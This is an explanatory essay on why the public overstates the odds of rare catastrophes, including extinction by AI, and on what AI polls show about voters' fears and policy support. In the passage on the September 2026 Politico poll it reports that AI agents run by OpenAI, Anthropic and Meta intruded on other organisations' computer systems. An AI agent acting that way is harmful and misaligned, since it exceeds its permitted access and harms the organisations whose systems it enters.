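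Relying on prior expectations makes more sense when events are rare. According to *What are we weighting for?* (2020), the relative error in an estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of cases. The error is therefore around 10% with 100 cases and around 100% with one. For human extinction, there are no past cases.

Landy and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula with two adjustable parameters. In the 14-country survey, the estimates typically differed from the truth by 17 percentage points, but from the formula's predictions by only 6. Because they chose the parameters to fit the same data, this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, but fitting two parameters to 98 averages leaves little room for overfitting.

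They found that people in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, sometimes by a factor of eight. Yet most of these estimates were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size, so any special explanation would need to account for why people didn't overestimate immigration even more.

A larger study supports this account. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found that people make the same errors about the size of groups with no political significance, such as Americans who own a washing machine or hold a valid passport. Fear and sensational reporting are unlikely to explain errors about such groups.

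### The compression formula

The formula uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 50% is 0, the logit of 20% is about −1.4, and the logit of 6% is about −2.8. On this scale, 6% is therefore as far from 20% as 20% is from 50%. The formula for compression is:

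logit(stated) = g × logit(true) + (1 − g) × logit(m)

Here m is the middle value towards which people move their estimates, and g is the weight they give to the truth. People state the true probability if g is 1 and always say m if g is 0, as Ann does when she gives every hazard 5%. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes an equivalent version of the formula and notes that experts betting on their own subject respond to probabilities with relatively little distortion, which means a g closer to 1.

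Suppose g is 0.25 and m is 20%. These values are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them for catastrophes. For a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the logit is −6.9, and a quarter of that is −1.73. Three-quarters of the logit of 20% is −1.04. The sum, −2.77, converts back to a probability of 5.9%.

| True probability | Stated probability | Level error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.1% | 11,000 times too high |
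| 1 in 1,000 | 5.9% | 59 times too high |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10 times too high |
| 62% | 29% | About half the true figure |

The second and third risks in the table are 1,000 and 10,000 times the first, but a person who compresses this strongly would put them at only about five and nine times the first. People whose answers resemble Ann's may therefore have some idea of which dangers are greater, even though their answers barely show it.

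Running the formula backwards to estimate what people really think would give figures less reliable than the originals. With a g of 0.25, the true odds vary with the fourth power of the stated odds, so doubling the stated odds multiplies the true odds by 16. The graduates in the 2022 survey gave extinction by AI a median probability of 2%, and Rethink Priorities' respondents gave it about 15%. The formula would turn these into 1 in 90,000 and about 6%, making the second some 5,000 times the first. It would magnify any difference caused by wording, mood or sampling between the two surveys just as much.

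The formula's predictions also depend heavily on g and m. YouGov's respondents estimated that 30% of adults are gay or lesbian (actually 3%) and that 21% are transgender (actually 0.6%). Those two answers imply a g of about 0.29 and an m of about 56%. With these values, the formula predicts an estimate of 32% for bisexuals, close to the 29% that people gave. So a g of around 0.25 is plausible for population shares, but an m of 20% is much too low.

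### Does the formula fit catastrophes?

Compression, unlike general inflation, can explain why the public gives high figures for extinction but only 35% for a much smaller AI disaster that superforecasters consider 70% likely. The table applies the illustrative values to six questions, treating superforecasters' medians as if they were the true probabilities. The last row comes from the 2026 panel, and the others come from the 2022 tournament and the survey alongside it.

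| Event | Superforecasters | Formula predicts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 1.1% | 0.001% |
| Extinction by nuclear weapons by 2030 | 0.001% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Extinction by nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.074% | 5.5% | 2% |
| Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 8% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 14% | 10% |
| AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% | 30% | 35% |

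The formula correctly predicts that the public's figure is above the superforecasters' for all five unlikely events and below it for the likely one. It predicts the sizes of these differences less well. Lowering m to 5% would bring both predictions for extinction by 2100 to within a percentage point of the public's 2%, but it would also reduce the prediction in the last row to 12%, far below the 35% that people gave.

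The formula clearly fails in the first row. It shrinks the superforecasters' tenfold difference between AI and nuclear weapons to less than twofold, but the public's difference was a thousandfold. A few changed answers could have moved the AI median a long way, but it is also possible that people in 2022 ruled out an AI apocalypse within eight years without adjusting towards a middle value.

Using 20%, or any other fixed number, as the middle value has a further problem. In the data used by the causes-of-death study, floods killed 205 of about 205 million Americans a year, or one in a million. The two groups of students overestimated that risk by a factor of only three to four, whereas the illustrative formula turns it into 1.1%. The students were estimating numbers of deaths instead of percentages, and their middle value was between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 800,000.

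The middle value, m, therefore seems to depend on the response format and the examples people have seen. This is consistent with the graduates' second survey, in which their median for extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. But if m can be anything from 56% to less than one in a million, the formula can be made to fit almost any answer about extinction after the fact. Researchers can test it only if they estimate m from other questions in the same format.

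Another version of the theory limits how extreme a probability people can take in. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) models the mind as cutting off log-odds at a lower and an upper bound. If the lower bound were at 1 in 1,000, people would treat every smaller probability as 1 in 1,000 and give the same answer for an asteroid, a natural pandemic and anything rarer. They would look like Ann for the rarest hazards, but would still distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

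### Carelessness, dread and the news

A few careless answers can make the average estimate too high for rare events and too low for likely ones, even if nobody has that bias. Suppose an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance and 90 out of 100 people know this, while the other ten type random numbers between 0 and 100. The average will be about 5%. If the true chance is 62%, the same group will average about 61%. Answers can't go below zero, so careless errors about rare events are nearly all too high.

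Careless answers from a minority could seriously distort studies that rely on means, including the work on population shares. They can't explain the findings of the deaths study, where medians gave essentially the same results as geometric means. They also can't explain the graduates' median of 2% for extinction by AI, unless about half of the graduates answered carelessly.

Dread could also raise estimates of extinction, as vividness raised estimates for tornadoes. But if dread of AI were the main influence, we would expect the public's estimate for the smaller AI disaster to be higher than the superforecasters' too, and it was half as high. Dread may still add to the effect of compression, particularly for extinction, which is much more frightening than $100 billion of damage.

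Research on minorities suggests that attention affects people's estimates separately from their prior expectations. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) describes experiments in which people viewed sets of faces and estimated how many were Black. When the true share was 45%, the average estimate was above 50%. This would make sense if Black faces attracted more attention, but people couldn't get above 50% by adjusting their estimates towards an expectation that a minority makes up less than half. People also overestimated a 25% share by more when the minority faces were Black than when they were white.

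*No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, 2022) had already disputed this last result, because people overestimate rare items even when the items are blue marbles among red ones. Kardosh and Sklar report that the result held up when the experiment was repeated. They accept that compression also contributes, so the disagreement is mostly about how much of the overestimation is due to attention.

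Different kinds of news exposure can affect people's estimates in different ways. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, surveyed 866 Americans about the share of people of color in their neighbourhood, city, state and country. White respondents who saw a lot of news about people of color were more likely to overestimate the national share, as were frequent users of social media. People who followed the news often were less likely to overestimate it. White respondents' social contacts mattered more than news coverage for estimates of their own neighbourhood.

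Nobody can learn about human extinction from the experiences of people they know, so their ideas about it have to come from indirect sources such as the news, films and conversation. But the correlations between media coverage of a group and estimates of its size don't show that coverage changes the estimates, since people who already think a group is large may notice more stories about it.

Researchers could separate the explanations by asking the same people, in one format, to estimate the chances of several catastrophes and of many events with known frequencies, including common ones. They would first work out each person's g and m from the known events, then use them to predict that person's answers about catastrophes. If compression alone explains the answers, the predictions should be about right for every hazard. If people dread AI in particular, their answers should be higher than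 predicted for AI but not for asteroids. Asking everyone again a month later would expose careless answers, because people who type random numbers won't repeat them.

Another good test would be to ask half the sample about survival instead of extinction. If the true extinction risk were 1 in 1,000, a person with the illustrative values would answer 5.9% when asked about extinction. Asked about survival, which has a true chance of 99.9%, the same person would answer only 67%, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. This mismatch depends on m being 20% for both questions. If m were 50%, the two answers would add up to 100%. Landy and colleagues point out that every question about a group could equally be about everyone outside it, which makes 50% the natural middle value for population shares. We don't know whether the same is true of catastrophes.

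### Thirty-eight forecasts with known outcomes

The 2022 tournament is a more direct test of the public's forecasts. The 38 questions with known answers covered AI, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the graduates were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, about ten times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants.

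Compression may be part of the reason. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and people who move every probability towards a middle value will do badly on those. Individually, even the specialists did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

But compression can also improve a forecast. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it went on to achieve. Applying the illustrative values would have raised their forecast to 12% and given them a better score.

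Scores like these are also of little use for judging the most extreme probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor showed with two imaginary forecasters. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. Overstating a 1% chance as 10% therefore adds about 70 times as much to the average penalty as overstating a one-in-a-million chance as 1.1%, although the first estimate is 10 times too high and the second is 11,000 times too high.

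Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of any long-term risk, though the more accurate graduates tended to give lower estimates of extinction. The graduates' poor results are therefore a reason to trust specialists more about the next few years, but a much weaker reason to trust them more about extinction.

The median forecast of the tournament's participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's separate mistakes partly cancelled out. Taking the median of lay estimates should also cancel some random errors, but it won't remove compression, since everyone who compresses a tiny probability overstates it. The next large batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, and the institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different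 views about extinction.

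## How much do public estimates tell us about the danger from AI?

Public estimates are very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, because people would probably give high figures even if AI were fairly safe. They are much better evidence of what voters fear and which policies voters would support.

People often give high probabilities for catastrophes that specialists consider very unlikely. They would therefore probably give a high probability for an AI catastrophe whether or not AI was dangerous, so their estimates are only weak evidence that it is. In the extreme case, if someone gives every hazard 5%, their 5% for AI is no evidence about AI.

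### A likelihood ratio for the public's 2%

A likelihood ratio shows how weak the evidence is. In this example, the risk from AI is high if the chance of extinction this century is at least 1% and low if it is below 0.1%, and values in between are ignored. If the public's median estimate had a 90% chance of being 2% or more when the risk is high, and an 80% chance when the risk is low, the likelihood ratio for such an estimate would be about 1.1. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

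If the public had a 90% chance of giving a median like the college graduates' 2% in 2022 when the risk is high, and an 80% chance when it isn't, that median would be 90/80, or 1.125, times as probable if the risk is high. Someone who began with even odds should then move to a probability of about 53%. If the public gave such figures mainly to serious hazards, the two chances might be 90% and 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1, and the same person should move to 90%.

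The table shows some cases in between. In all of them, if the risk is high, the chance of a median of 2% or more stays at 90%.

| Chance of a median of 2% or more if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Someone who began at 50% moves to | Someone who began at 10% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 11% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 50% |

To fill in the first column properly, researchers would have to ask about many hazards with low benchmarks and count how many got 2% or more. The only decent case so far is extinction by nuclear weapons, which the graduates also put at 2% and superforecasters put at 0.074%. Laplace's rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which turns one out of one into two out of three, or 67%. With that figure in the first column, a starting probability of 50% would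 move to about 57%.

Even that case is disputable, because the nuclear experts' median estimate was 0.55%, which is too high to count as a low risk. Some evidence also suggests that 80% is too pessimistic about the public, since the graduates' estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction before 2030 was far below 1%.

The 2% threshold makes sense only for answers in percentages. If people give tiny figures for every catastrophe when they answer in the form "1 in X", the graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million for AI is as poor a guide to the danger as their estimate of 2%.

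More polls wouldn't help much either. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. This is good evidence that the opinion is real and not a product of one question's wording, but it is hardly any better than a single poll as evidence about AI itself. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would have a combined ratio of about 3.2 and raise a probability of 50% to 76%. Ten polls aren't independent in this way, because whatever habit raises the answers in one will raise them in the next. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that averaging specialists' forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

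### Weak evidence of danger isn't evidence of safety

The fact that people exaggerate other dangers is not evidence that AI is safe. Suppose someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then took a poll as strong evidence and moved to 50%. If they later learn that the public gives high figures to everything, they should go back to about 11%. They have no reason to go below 10%, because a poll with a likelihood ratio even slightly above 1 is still weak evidence of danger.

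A low public estimate would have been more informative than a high one. With the same illustrative inputs, the chance of a median below 2% is 10% if the risk is high and 20% if it is low. Such a median would lower a 50% probability that the risk is high to 33%, whereas a high median would raise it only to 53%. The public usually gives high figures, so a low one for AI would have been surprising, and it might have reflected knowledge about the risk.

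### Can we correct for the exaggeration?

Another idea is to measure how much people overestimate a hazard that scientists understand well, then divide their estimate for AI by the same factor. If people put the chance of extinction by asteroid this century at 2%, for example, that would be 20,000 times Ord's estimate of one in a million. Dividing the graduates' 2% for AI by 20,000 would give one in a million for AI too.

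But the correction would give one in a million however dangerous AI was. Whenever people give two hazards the same estimate, it assigns one hazard's benchmark to the other. The table applies the correction to the graduates' 2% estimate for AI, using factors from four sources. The asteroid estimate is the imaginary one, and the others come from the 2022 survey and the 2026 panel.

| Source of the correction factor | Public | Benchmark | "Corrected" risk from AI |
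|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by asteroid | 2% (imaginary) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 2% | 0.074% | 0.074% |
| Extinction by nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 2% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, superforecasters | 35% | 70% | 4% |

The highest result is 40,000 times the lowest, although every row starts from the same estimate for AI. The last row doubles that estimate because the public's figure for the smaller AI disaster was lower than the superforecasters'. Reversing the compression formula wouldn't be any more reliable, because it magnifies the noise in the answers.

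Finding the right factor for AI requires a benchmark for AI, and the existing ones disagree about whether the graduates' 2% is too high or too low. If we had an AI benchmark as good as the one for asteroids, we would use it directly instead of correcting the public's figure.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another difficulty. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one. AI risk has no such baseline, because people create the hazard, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Two people could therefore put the chance of extinction by AI at 1% and 10% and disagree only about how hard developers will try to prevent it.

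### Rank and change over time

AI's rank among hazards might be more informative than the level of the estimate, because any habit of giving high figures should affect all hazards. But the public doesn't rank hazards very well. In 2025, Americans still named asteroids more often than AI as a likely cause of extinction, although the measured risk from asteroids is tiny.

In a 2023 article, 80,000 Hours welcomed the public's concern about AI but called some of the other concerns in the same poll "off base". It considered extinction by climate change not very likely, and extinction by asteroids even less so. Accepting only the answers one already agrees with would be a poor way to learn about the hazards. But 80,000 Hours mainly used the poll to decide how openly to talk about AI, and that decision doesn't depend on whether the public is right about asteroids.

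Changes over time are more promising as evidence of the danger. The share of Americans who name AI unprompted has more than tripled since December 2022, and a constant habit in how people answer surveys can't explain that. AI became far more capable in those years, but people also heard far more about it, and either could have caused the rise.

It is hard to tell how much the Politico poll of September 2026 reflects the danger from AI and how much it reflects recent news. About two-thirds of Americans in the poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" and that the interviews took place from 13 to 15 September. Days earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, a researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our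 lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called for AI companies to slow down. In the preceding months, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, as Hendrix (2026) describes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

If the intrusions made people more worried, those people were responding to real evidence, but the poll adds nothing once we have examined the intrusions ourselves. The poll is even weaker evidence if the publicity caused the worry, because publicity can raise fear when the danger hasn't changed. For example, more people told Ipsos in 2022 than in 2021 that they expected an asteroid to hit the Earth, although the increase wasn't caused by an actual asteroid.

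Comparisons between countries suggest that people's worries depend on much more than the size of the danger. In Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), Gallup reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, while people in Western countries express high levels of worry. Extinction would kill people in every country, so the true chance that AI causes it is the same everywhere. But opinions about AI in general can differ for good reasons, since AI may threaten more jobs in one country than in another. People in some countries may also be better informed.

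The same problem arises within the United States, where 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Either at least one party's supporters are responding to something other than the risk, or the two groups weigh the same risk very differently.

### Is the public repeating what specialists say?

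Even a well-founded public opinion might add nothing to what we already know. Suppose specialists' warnings are three times as likely if the risk from AI is high as if it is low. Someone who initially thought high and low risk equally likely should put the probability of high risk at 75% after hearing the warnings. If the public's opinion rests only on those same warnings, it isn't further evidence, and counting it as another ratio of 3 to 1 would wrongly raise the probability to 90%. If the public also had a little information of its own, worth a ratio of 1.2 to 1, the correct probability would be about 78%.

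Some polls come close to directly measuring how much the public repeats warnings from the AI field. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the public statement on extinction risk, which prominent AI researchers and industry figures had signed. Agreement partly reflects trust in the people who signed it. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

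But the public's estimates are at least partly independent of what experts say. The graduates gave theirs before ChatGPT came out and before the best-known warnings about AI. They also rated nuclear extinction much more likely than the nuclear experts did, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were copying specialists. Still, the same habit that raised their nuclear estimate may also have produced their AI estimate.

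David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has also disputed the specialists' sincerity. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he presented the alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that the Anthropic researcher's resignation was "orchestrated". Whether or not he is right, the public's agreement with the warnings is weak evidence, because people are repeating either propaganda or an honest opinion that we should count only once.

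In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are behind much of the campaign to dismiss warnings about AI risk as a "psyop", but accepts that many well-funded groups are also working to spread those warnings. Both sides have reasons to campaign whether or not AI is dangerous, so a change in public opinion may show only which side is campaigning more effectively.

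### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would keep these numbers out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely even on specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They think forecasters have no comparable events, reliable model or relevant track record that could convince a sceptic.

Members of the public have no better model than specialists do, and the graduates did much worse on short-range questions. But the gap between the public and specialists may be smaller than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons from the 2022 tournament and found mostly the kind of speculation that ordinary people engage in when they talk about superintelligent machines.

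Part of their case is that political legitimacy requires a government that restricts people's freedom to be able to explain why, without relying on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A regulator could show a sceptic the asteroid calculation. But if the regulator's only reason for banning a model is that the median respondent said 2%, the sceptic can reasonably ask where the respondents got that figure.

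They also worry about how officials might use the numbers. A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the harm from an outcome by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, the graduates' answer of 2% implies 160 million expected deaths from AI, which would justify almost any precaution. Their answer of 1 in 30 million, given in a different format, implies about 270 expected deaths over the rest of the century, which would justify very little. Policy should not depend on which format the interviewer chose.

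Narayanan and Kapoor would still let governments use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. For extinction risk, they recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. That rule is sensible, but they also reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected that they can't be confident of this if the risk is as hard to estimate as they say. The reader also asked whether policies should be beneficial if the risk is high too, which seems a fair addition to their rule.

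### Campaigners and critics

People on both sides of the argument over AI policy now use polls about extinction, mostly to show what the public wants. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the Politico figure alongside a call from Senator Chris Van Hollen to "pump the brakes" until there are rules for AI. The 63% includes 26% who considered the risk only "moderate" and may not fear it.

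The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, commissioned a poll in which 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Respondents rated extinction among the top reasons not to develop it. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) collects polls from many organisations to argue that voters want regulation. These are arguments about democracy, so they could succeed even if every respondent misjudged the probability of extinction.

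Roser cites Quinnipiac's figure of 73% and writes that most Americans "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten human survival. That is fair as long as "a risk" can mean a tiny one. Roser also writes that the industry must take such concerns more seriously if it wants the public's trust. This argument doesn't depend on how large the risk is, since a company can lose the public's trust over a danger that doesn't exist.

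To avoid unreliable results, Roser leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to take. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. An error of 17 points would be serious in a poll on extinction, where a minority of careless answers can produce an alarming headline.

Critics object that some campaigners use polls to shape opinion as well as to measure it. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but attacks organisations that survey the public to find the messages that will turn people against AI. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, describes a Blue Rose Research survey that showed respondents a script for a political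 advertisement. According to the script, AI was "projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years, a figure for which ITIF found no credible basis. The researchers then measured how much the script moved respondents towards Democratic candidates.

That survey was about jobs, but campaigners could test claims about extinction in the same way, and any figure they collected afterwards would be useless as evidence about AI. ITIF still grants that the public's underlying anxieties aren't manufactured. A misleading advertisement can cause real fear, and politicians will have to deal with that fear whatever its source.

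### What voters fear and will support

A survey about policy doesn't have the benchmark problem, because public opinion is what it is meant to measure. If researchers want to know whether Americans support safety standards, they don't need a figure from physicists or AI researchers to check the answers against. The wording of the questions and the choice of sample can still affect the results.

Most Americans want AI developed more slowly. Hendrix found five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll on regulation. The table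 lists these two polls with three others.

| Poll | Position | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | AI is good enough, so developers should pause | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute | Advanced AI needs an immediate pause until there is proof of its safety | 64% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | It is very or extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation | 77% |
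| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | AI companies should have independent safety standards | 86% |

Milder measures generally get more support. Answers to the two questions about a pause differed by 16 points, perhaps because the pause in one of them would end once AI was safe, or because the Politico poll let people choose to continue development for its benefits instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

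Support for these policies doesn't depend entirely on a fear of extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed safety standards and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% backed the standards without that concern. Conversely, in the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and didn't choose a pause.

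About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The 64% who think AI is moving too fast therefore include people whose main worry isn't extinction, like the truck driver Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, who worried most about self-driving trucks.

It is harder to tell how much voters care. In the Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters considered AI regulation very or extremely urgent, but in the poll described by Jain, which began the day after Fox published its results, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Both figures can be right, because almost any serious problem sounds urgent when an interviewer asks about it alone, but people who can pick only two issues have to choose between AI and things like the cost of living. The 6% is probably a better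 guide to how people will vote, and the 77% to how they would react if Congress passed a law regulating AI.

Campaigners who want public pressure for regulation may gain little from warning about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that the 2023 statement on extinction risk attracted attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI.

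Voters who now treat extinction by AI as a remote possibility might quickly make AI a priority after a serious accident, even one that killed very few people. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. The end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened.
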